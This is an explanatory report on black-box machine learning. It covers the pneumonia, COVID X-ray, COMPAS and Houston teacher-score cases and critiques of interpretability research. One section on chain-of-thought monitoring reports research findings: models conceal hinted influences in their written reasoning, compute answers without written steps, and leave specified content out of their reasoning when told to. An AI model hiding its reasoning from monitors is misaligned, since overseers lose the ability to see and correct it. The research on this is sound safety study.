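# The black-box problem in machine learning and the distance between interpretability research and real-world use

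## What makes a machine-learning model a black box

A machine-learning model is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. When a bank's model rejects a loan application or a hospital's model rates a patient as high-risk, neither the staff who use the model nor the engineers who built it can explain why. Interpretability research tries to explain how such models work or why they gave a particular output. The field has produced many methods over the past decade, but critics, often from within the field, keep complaining that these methods seldom change real decisions.

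Whether a model is a black box depends partly on who is trying to understand it. A loan formula that a bank's analysts know by heart can be a black box to an applicant they refuse. Other models are opaque to everybody because of how machine learning works.

### How a model gets its weights

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Programmers choose the form of the formula and a procedure for adjusting the weights, and the procedure then sets them from examples. Suppose a lender has records of past loans and wants a score built from three features of each applicant. Training might arrive at this:

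score = 2 + 0.3 × (years in current job) − 1.5 × (missed payments) − 4 × (debt as a share of income)

The lender approves anyone who scores above zero. An applicant with five years in the job, one missed payment and debts equal to a quarter of income scores 2 + 1.5 − 1.5 − 1 = 1 and gets the loan. A second missed payment would lower the score to −0.5, and the lender would refuse. Anyone can check this by hand, and the applicant can see that each missed payment lowers any applicant's score by 1.5 points.

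The weights come from repeated small corrections. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns the score into an estimated probability of repayment, which for a score of 1 is 0.73. If the records show that this borrower defaulted, the estimate was 0.73 too high, and the training procedure shifts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. The size of the shift is the error times the value of the feature times a small constant. With a constant of 0.01, the weight on missed payments moves from −1.5 to about −1.507 and the weight on years in the job from 0.3 to about 0.264. The procedure runs through all the records, usually many times, until the estimates stop improving.

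A neural network learns in the same way, but its formula has layers of weighted sums instead of one. Each unit in a layer (a "neuron") adds up its weighted inputs, typically replaces a negative total with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. A modest network for the same lender, with two layers of a hundred units each, has 10,601 adjustable numbers. The lender can print out every one of them, but a missed payment now enters a hundred different sums, with a positive weight in some and a negative weight in others, and whether a given sum counts at all depends on what the other two features have added to it. A missed payment therefore no longer changes the output by a fixed amount. With three features, the lender could at least chart the network's output for a wide range of applicants. This isn't feasible when the input is an image of a million pixels or a page of text, and large language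 models have billions of weights or more.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) states that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. These mechanisms can be quite different from the way a person would do the same task. One of the paper's examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which nine plus five makes two. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. The network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. Other examples have more obvious practical consequences. Image models tend to recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and some have identified a fish by the fingers of the angler holding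 it up. A model that relies on the fingers can still score well on test photographs, because anglers hold up their fish in those too, so its accuracy does not reveal the problem.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity that people often treat as one. The first is secrecy, where a company or state keeps its model confidential to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or statistics. The third is the scale and form of the learned calculation, which does not match the way people reason. Burrell's example is a network that reads handwritten digits. Its internal units do not divide the job into parts that a person would name, such as finding a closed loop or a horizontal bar.

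Each cause of opacity calls for a different remedy. If the lender refuses to disclose its three-feature score, the score stays opaque to the applicant however simple it is, and a disclosure law or an outside audit would help. Publishing the network's 10,601 weights would end the secrecy but would not help the applicant understand the network. People who lack the skill to understand a model need education, or experts who can act on their behalf. Interpretability research can also help these people, but only where its explanations make sense to someone without training.

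The proper target of interpretability research is the opacity that comes from a model's scale and form. Secrecy can still get in the way, because many of the methods need access to a model's weights and internal calculations, and the companies with the most capable models usually keep those private.

### Three families of response

The oldest response is to avoid the problem by using an interpretable model, one simple enough by design for a person to follow its whole calculation. The lender's score is one example. Others are short decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the results. Researchers disagree about how much less accurate interpretable models are, if at all.

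Post hoc explanation leaves the black box unchanged and uses a separate method after training to explain its behaviour. This approach became more important with the rise of large neural networks, and Sharkey and colleagues describe its main question as why a model made a particular decision. The most common form is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in one output; LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. Applied to the lender's network, such a method might calculate that missed payments lowered one applicant's result by 0.9 and debt lowered it by 0.4. Unlike the weights in the simple score, these figures hold for only one applicant, and they come from a separate calculation that can misdescribe the network's own. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes, and a post hoc explanation can be clear and persuasive even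 when its faithfulness is very low.

Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's weights and its activations, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches. Researchers can take the network apart, guess what each part does and test the guess, or they can start with a concept and look for whatever corresponds to it inside the network. Single neurons, the obvious parts to start with, turned out to respond to several unrelated things at once. Much of the field's toolkit is therefore designed to find directions, which are patterns spread across many neurons.

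A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property, such as whether the text a model is processing is in French. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. A steering vector is a direction in the activations that researchers add or subtract while the model runs to change its behaviour. They often find it by taking the average activations on texts that have some property and subtracting the average on texts that lack it. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance, but they hope that each direction stands for one concept.

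Researchers do not agree on terminology. Some use "interpretability" only for models that are simple by design and "explainable AI" for post hoc methods, while others treat the two terms as synonyms. Sharkey and colleagues note that even "mechanistic interpretability" is used inconsistently. In this report, "interpretability" means the whole field, including work called explainable AI, and an "interpretable model" is one that a person can follow from beginning to end.

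### Why written reasoning does not settle the matter

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and anyone can read them. This somewhat reduces the need for interpretability research on language models, though less than a reader of the steps might suppose. It doesn't help with a credit model or a scan classifier, which writes no text.

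The argument for reading a model's chain of thought rests on how these models are built. Nearly all the leading ones are Transformers, in which information passes up through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a fragment of text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a result from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the text the model has written. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack has room for must therefore pass through the chain of thought, which the model uses as scratch paper. So on hard enough tasks, part of the computation is readable in the text. Korbak and colleagues caution that other relevant reasoning may never reach the text, that harmless-looking steps can sit alongside something quite different in the activations, and that on easier tasks the model need not rely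 on the text at all.

According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), reasoning is faithful if the prompt shapes the written steps and the steps determine the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt also affects the answer directly, and the steps may contribute little to it. Researchers can look for this direct effect by adding a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and checking whether the steps mention it. In experiments described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), models usually gave the hinted answer, often where they would have chosen another without the hint, and justified that answer in writing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a figure below 20% for reasoning models.

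Those two models date from early 2025, and a model can often answer short questions with planted hints without written reasoning, so the results probably exaggerate the problem for long, difficult work. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, and a finding that models can keep writing steps long after they have settled on an answer. In multi-step mathematics, researchers have seen the opposite fault, where a model makes an error in a written step but still reaches the right answer without writing down the correction.

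An incomplete record can still be useful. Developers increasingly have one AI system read another's chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, and *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this works better than watching the system's actions alone. But this monitoring requires only some sign of trouble, whereas a refused applicant, or a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, needs to know the considerations that actually produced the result.

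The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before their release, announced in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties monitors depend on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the announcement, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, though they had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI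 gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

One likely cause is that the underlying models are improving. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without written steps and how well they control what the steps contain, as indicators of how easy they are to monitor. Reasoning without written steps improved as the base model got better at predicting text, and also with some changes of architecture. Control over the steps could increase with reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures "imperfect proxies" but expects monitoring through the chain of thought to become harder as models become more capable. Its earlier findings, from March 2026, were more reassuring. Models were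 surprisingly poor at controlling their written reasoning, and they got worse at it with more training after the initial stage. The two sets of findings are hard to reconcile on the effect of later training.

Changes in architecture may matter most in the long run, because the argument that hard reasoning must appear in the text depends on the limit set by a fixed stack of layers. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that new designs could remove that limit. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly one such design, a "looped" Transformer. A looped model sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Steps that an older model had to put into words can then stay in the activations, where a reader of the text will not find them and only mechanistic interpretability tools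 might.

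## Why opacity is a practical and an ethical problem

Opacity is a practical problem because when nobody can follow how a model reaches its outputs, a serious error can stay hidden until it harms someone. It is an ethical problem because people may have to live with decisions they cannot check or contest. Either problem can occur without the other. A hospital model with a hidden fault endangers patients even if they all agreed to its use, and a defendant whose risk score is secret cannot check it even if it is correct.

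### How a pneumonia model came to treat asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for them, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum like the lender's score in the previous section. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1.) The team nevertheless decided the networks were too risky to use on patients.

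The warning came from a less accurate method the team was also testing, which produced readable if-then rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the rule would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

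The team did not see this fault in the networks themselves but inferred it, because the networks had been trained on the same records. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they could not find out what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually quick treatment, and a network might then have learned to treat pregnancy as protective too. Logistic regression had the same fault, but the team could see the weight it gave asthma and change it, so they went ahead only with models they could interpret.

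Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem two decades later with records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained a generalised additive model with a curve for each of 46 features and ten terms for pairs of features. The logistic function converts the model's score into a probability, so a score of about −2.2 means a 10% risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that 10% risk to about 23% or more.

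The researchers found the asthma pattern again in the curves. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. They suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate curve led them to discover that the data had no values between 40 and 120, apparently because hospitals had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

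An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the asthma problem. Patients in the test set had received the same kind of care as those in the training set, so rating asthmatics as low-risk improved the model's score. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana described the unrepaired model as correct for a health insurer but unsafe for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care, whereas a doctor is deciding who will get that care.

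The opacity in this case came from the model itself. The researchers had built the networks and could look at every weight.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the accuracy had another cause, and trained their own networks in the same way. Their 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, while the 408 X-rays of patients with the disease came from an online collection of images taken from scientific papers and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. A network could do well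 by recognising the source, without learning anything about lungs.

The networks had an AUC of 0.995 on new images from the same two sources. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, the AUC was 0.70, so the networks had lost more than half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers had expected networks trained on the Spanish images to do better, because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. The AUC of those networks fell from 0.992 to 0.76 when they were tested on the other dataset.

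The researchers could tell from this drop that something was wrong, but not what. To find out, they made saliency maps, which are feature attributions for the pixels of an image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19.

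The researchers then trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but they also added or removed the letters and changed the image borders.

Neither method proves that the classifier depended on the letters, so DeGrave and colleagues tested this by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. The positive image's score also fell, but not enough to change the diagnosis. These figures are for one pair of images, but moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray also raised the estimate, and patients' shoulders sat higher in the positive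 images.

Here too the opacity came from the model, since the images were public and the researchers had trained the networks themselves. The shortcut came from the data, and the opacity of the networks hid it. A simpler model would not have avoided the shortcut, since a smaller network and a logistic regression on features extracted by a network lost as much accuracy on the Spanish images.

The damage was probably small. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked. Several hospitals had installed at least one of these models, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

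*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) names shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found no clinically viable X-ray or scan models. It adds that the problem is not specific to COVID-19 and that more training data does not necessarily help. It proposes inspecting the data before training, with software that checks large collections of X-rays and picks out images for a person to review.

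Some evidence suggests that better data does help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. These classifiers could predict the diagnosis from image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. However, such a classifier can detect only a kind of shortcut that somebody has already thought of, and saliency maps can point to others.

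### A secret score at sentencing

The best-known ethical case involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants from one to ten on their risk of reoffending. In Wisconsin, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk scores, and imposed six years of confinement followed by five of supervision.

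Loomis appealed, partly because defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information and he could not check the information used in his case. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighted the factors. An expert for the defence testified that the court did not know whether the tool compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin or from another state.

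In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as the number of previous arrests, and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. It also accepted the judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But it ruled that a score may not be the deciding factor, and that reports must warn judges about the secrecy of the method, the lack of a Wisconsin validation study, concerns about bias against minorities and the need to keep the tool up to date.

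These warnings caution judges but do not help a defendant find a mistake. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked, and "few answers were available". The court had also refused a brief in which Northpointe offered to discuss the tool. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

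Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that COMPAS, often cited as an example of black-box machine learning, isn't machine learning. Its documentation describes a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several sub-scores, which come from a questionnaire of up to 137 items. COMPAS is opaque because the weights and scoring rules are secret. A defence expert who had them could recalculate a score.

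Secrecy also misled outsiders. Rudin and colleagues checked the documentation against data from Broward County, Florida. The lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, lay on a curve rather than the straight line that a plain weighted sum would produce.

The news organisation ProPublica concluded that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar criminal histories. Rudin and colleagues argue that this conclusion is invalid because ProPublica assumed a different relationship between age and score from the one in their own reconstruction of the formula. They can't confirm their reconstruction, because only the company that produces the scores knows the formula. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores, and could not tell whether these were errors.

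*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* describes a prisoner named Rodríguez who was refused parole because of an erroneous COMPAS score. Keeping COMPAS secret may not even have made it more accurate, since *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) reports that a simple linear formula predicts reoffending just as well.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

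Houston's school district used a secret score to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The score came from EVAAS, a system owned by the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the average progress across Texas, then divided the difference by its margin of error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The score made up half of a teacher's appraisal for several years, and the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In three successive years, about 20%, 24% and 25% of those teachers left.

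The teachers' union sued, and *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes what teachers could find out about their scores. They received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. SAS would not reveal its calculations to the teachers or even to the district, which admitted that it never audited the scores. The union's expert had far more access to the computer code than any teacher would have, and still could not reproduce the scores.

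The district acknowledged that mistakes could happen but said it would not promptly correct a wrong score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score. The judge also reasoned that if one wrong score can alter all the others, a teacher can't verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's.

The judge held that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and let them proceed with their claim that this violated their right to a fair procedure. The ruling allowed SAS to keep its secrets but did not allow the district to use them to justify an unfair dismissal process. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported in October that the case had ended in a settlement. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the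 district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge.

The opacity again came from secrecy, but publishing the formula alone would not have been enough, because teachers also needed the other pupils' test results. The two courts reached different outcomes mainly because the scores mattered more in Houston. The Wisconsin court found that COMPAS had made no difference to the sentence, whereas in Houston a low score was an official ground for dismissal.

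Both cases are strong evidence that people need to be able to contest decisions, but weaker evidence that interpretability research is needed, because disclosure would have solved most of the problem. Disclosure would not have been enough if the systems had been large neural networks.

### Whether validation can replace explanation

Some philosophers think medicine should worry less about explanation and more about testing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London disputes the view that doctors should trust a model only if it is accurate and either it or the expert using it can justify its recommendations from medical knowledge. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls London's reasoning a consistency argument that medicine should hold models to the same standards of evidence as its other interventions.

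Medicine already accepts treatments that nobody fully understands. An essay on the BMJ's blogs notes that doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood, although the reason it works is poorly understood. Medical knowledge has gaps, so a doctor who ignored a model whenever its advice lacked a plausible justification would sometimes reject the best option.

The pneumonia project shows that requiring explainable models can make predictions less accurate. On one dataset, when the neural networks compared a patient who died with one who survived, they ranked the survivor as higher risk about 14% of the time, compared with 23% for logistic regression. If no interpretable model can match the networks' accuracy, choosing one anyway will leave some patients worse off.

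The difficulty is deciding what counts as validation. Evidence for a drug comes from trials in which some patients receive it and others do not. The accuracy figures in the pneumonia and X-ray studies came from past records, and the X-ray networks scored 0.995 on such a test. Testing at other hospitals revealed the fault before anyone made a saliency map, which supports London's position. But DeGrave and colleagues warn that such testing won't always reveal a fault, because some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Their networks could identify a patient's sex from X-rays taken at hospitals outside the training data. If men had COVID-19 more often than women at both the training and test hospitals, a network that relied on sex would appear accurate at both.

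The asthma fault would have been even harder to catch this way, because the records of any hospital that sends asthmatics to intensive care would appear to confirm it. A trial in which the model's advice decided who was admitted could reveal the fault, but only by putting asthmatic patients in danger. The pneumonia project was planning a clinical trial, and the team left the networks out because it could not inspect them to judge whether they were safe to test.

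The consistency argument is a good reason to demand better trials, but it does not show that accuracy on past data is enough, or how much explanations help once a model is in use. Patients benefit only if doctors respond sensibly to a model's output, so a slightly less accurate model could do more good if doctors can tell when to overrule it.

Validation also does not solve the ethical problem, because it measures how well a tool works on average. A study by New York State found that COMPAS predicted reoffending with satisfactory accuracy, but that finding would not help a defendant whose score was based on an arrest record with a typing error. In the Houston case, one of the teachers' own experts agreed that there was fairly good evidence linking EVAAS scores to teachers' effect on test results, and the judge ruled that using such a "blunt" tool was rational enough to be constitutional.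 The judge still allowed the teachers to proceed with their separate complaint that they could not check their individual scores.

### The comparison with human judgement

People can't fully explain their own decisions either. London argues that medical expertise is less open to explanation than many people assume. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar point in favour of risk scores, saying that without them, decisions about treatment and supervision had often rested on "a judge's intuition or a correctional officer's standard practice". It would be unreasonable to reject a model because its decisions can't be fully explained, since no judge or doctor meets that standard.

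But a judge has to give reasons on the record. Even if those aren't the real reasons, a defendant can dispute them and a higher court can find them inadequate. The appeal court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had given reasons besides the COMPAS score, including the seriousness of the crime. Loomis could dispute the answers that went into COMPAS but not the way it combined them. An error in a widely used model also recurs wherever people use it, whereas a judge's blind spot affects only that judge's cases.

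The demand to be able to check a result also arises where no algorithm is involved. The Houston judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The laboratory's methods were well established, and the controllers had been able to question its director. The appeal court still overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested.

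## The charge that interpretability research is far from real problems

Doctors, defendants and teachers have reasons to want an explanation of a model's output, but critics say interpretability research seldom helps them. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. The ten authors are interpretability researchers themselves, including Cynthia Rudin, who tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula.

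The charge combines several complaints that critics have made since about 2016. The evidence for them varies a good deal, and a reply to one often does not address the others.

### Five complaints

The oldest complaint is that researchers do not say what an explanation is for. Zachary Lipton argued in 2016 that they want interpretability for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, and that they often call a model interpretable without defining the word. Suppose a lender attaches a feature attribution to every loan refusal. An engineer might use it to find a bug, a regulator to look for discrimination, and an applicant to decide what to change. The same attribution could help one of them and mislead another, so judging it requires knowing who will use it and for what.

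The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2019 that if "interpretability" has no precise meaning, nobody can tell whether a method has achieved it. She added that people may do better to pursue the aims behind it by other means. A lender worried about discrimination, for instance, can compare refusals and repayments across groups without looking inside the model.

Moshkovitz and colleagues find the same vagueness in the methods' settings. LIME explains one output by making many altered copies of the input, running them through the model and fitting a weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The user has to decide what counts as close, and a different choice can produce a different explanation. Nobody has specified what this setting stands for. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since they must decide how many directions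 may be active at once without an agreed definition of the concepts they hope to find.

Another complaint is that the tests are too easy. In 2017 Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted tests of explanations into three levels. In an application-grounded evaluation, the people who do a job use the explanations on the real task. In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified version of the task. A functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants, and researchers instead calculate a number, such as how few features an explanation mentions. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that researchers often improve such numbers without checking whether a better score helps anyone do their job.

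The models can be as artificial as the tests. Researchers worked out how a small network does clock arithmetic, a task that doesn't require a neural network. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University, who defends the field, still advises colleagues to analyse "problems that really matter" and not only toy problems that illustrate how a method works.

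Critics also object to what researchers compare their methods with. If a new saliency map beats an older one on some score, a radiologist still doesn't know whether either is better than no map at all. Simple baselines can also be stronger than expected, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite work in which such baselines did better than sparse autoencoders at steering language models.

Tim Miller argued in 2017 that interpretability research leaves out the users. In Miller's view, researchers mostly rely on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation, although psychologists and philosophers have studied for decades how people explain things to each other. Miller and colleagues reviewed 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI that year. Four referred to relevant social science, one built a model on it, and none included tests with people.

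The remaining complaint is about incentives. Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field works in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what they should achieve or how to tell whether they achieve it. They want conference reviewers to treat a well-formulated problem or a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in its own right. They also suspect that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because these are slow and expensive.

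### What the counts of papers show

Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure some of this using papers from six meetings of three large machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) between 2023 and 2025. They kept papers whose abstracts contained a word such as "interpretable", then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick out the 617 that were mainly about explaining models. Gemini then answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper's claims.

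About 77% of the papers presented a new method as their main contribution, and 11% reported a user study. Only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability, while 56% tested faithfulness.

Moshkovitz and colleagues checked Gemini's accuracy on only 25 randomly drawn pairs of a paper and a question. They answered these by hand and agreed with Gemini on 22, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere between about 70% and 96%. The pairs were spread over 20 questions, about one each, so the check cannot confirm the result for any single question. This matters most for rare features such as user studies. If Gemini had wrongly found a user study in just 5% of the papers without one, nearly half of the reported user studies would not exist. The share of papers reported to have one stayed between 9% and 11% across the six meetings, which makes a fluke unlikely but does not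 rule out a systematic mistake.

The 77% is also hard to interpret because machine-learning conferences publish a lot of new methods on every topic, and Moshkovitz and colleagues give no figure for other fields. New methods may be no more common in interpretability research than in the rest of machine learning.

According to Gemini, 76% of the papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete downstream impact in their experiments, which seems to contradict the charge. The figure is high mostly because of how the question was worded. Its examples of impact were debugging a model, improving its performance and identifying spurious correlations, all of which a researcher can do in the laboratory with a standard image dataset. So the 76% does not show that anyone outside the research team used the methods. It does suggest that most researchers are trying to be useful, and that the problem lies in the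 later step of testing whether they have succeeded.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much bleaker figure. The team worked with a librarian for three months to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", which left 253 papers, 16 of them off topic. Three people read each of the other 237 and found that 128 had tested their method with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

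This figure is a minimum, and probably far below the true share. Suh and colleagues did not read the 18,001 papers that lacked the search phrases, and some of those must have included tests with people that the abstract did not mention or described differently. The published search terms pair "human" or "user" with words such as "experiment", "test", "trial" and "interview", but not with "study". An abstract that reported "a user study with forty radiologists" would not have counted unless it also used one of the listed phrases. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the true share would be only 7%.

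The hand-checked result is more reliable. Of the 237 papers whose titles or abstracts suggested people had taken part in an evaluation, 109 included no test of their method with people. In some, researchers had compared a model's output with labels people had written earlier, or had used human data only for training. In others, researchers argued that their model was explainable by design and so needed no test. Eleven of the 253 papers cited Miller's 2017 critique, and five of those had no human evaluation.

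Suh and colleagues also cite two counts done by hand. Nauta and colleagues examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five included tests with users, while one in three offered only a few examples that looked convincing. Wells and Bednarz looked at 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning and found no user testing in 17.

| Who counted | Papers | Source of the papers | Share tested with people |
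|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 23 | A 2017 workshop on explainable AI | 0% |
| Wells and Bednarz | 25 | Research on explaining reinforcement learning | 32% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 300 | Leading AI conferences | About 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | The Scopus database | At least 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | Three machine-learning conferences | 11% |

At machine-learning conferences, probably between a tenth and a fifth of interpretability papers include user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same procedure to 2025 papers from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference, and found about a fifth at each. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

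A low share is not necessarily a fault. A paper that makes an established method run faster doesn't need to test it on doctors again, and Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted functionally grounded tests, which calculate a number instead of studying people, where earlier work with people had shown that the number was a good substitute. But Moshkovitz and colleagues say that this earlier work has mostly not been done, which is a more serious failing than the lack of a user study in any one paper.

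### What people who use the methods report

Because counts of papers do not measure how methods are used outside research, Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 43 people with experience of interpretability methods, asking each about a recent project. Nine had used only interpretable models, so the main results cover the other 34. Of these, 24 worked at universities and six in industry, so the survey is a poor guide to practice in banks or hospitals.

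The answers were more favourable than one would expect from the paper's argument. Fifteen of the 34 people said the methods had helped significantly with their goals, and another eleven said moderately. Only one said they had not helped at all. The most common goals were to understand patterns in data and to increase trust, followed by debugging. Three people mentioned complying with regulations.

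But many of the same people had little idea whether their explanations were right. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight had not evaluated correctness at all. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Only four people had conducted a user study. When choosing a method, 18 were influenced by good documentation or ease of use, while ten cited rigorous research. Feature attribution was the most popular family of methods, and the 24 people who had used it named 16 different techniques.

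The high ratings are weak evidence that the methods work. An explanation that confirms what an engineer already believes will seem helpful whether or not it is faithful. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge this, citing an earlier study in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. They also note that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

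The survey results also give the critics limited support. Moshkovitz and colleagues state that explanations rarely influence real workflows, but the published survey questions did not cover whether an explanation had changed a decision. The closest evidence is that 13 of the 34 respondents had trouble fitting the methods into their existing work, which is a common difficulty but not one that most of them reported.

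Interviews show more clearly who receives explanations. For a 2020 paper, Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. They found that most of the explanations in use went to the engineers who had built the model, who used them for debugging. Few reached the people affected by the model's decisions. The interviews predate today's language models, and organisations that agree to discuss their use of explanations may not be typical. The more recent survey supports the finding, though less strongly. Of its 34 respondents, 21 had intended their explanations for other machine-learning specialists, 17 for experts in another field and ten for people without expertise.

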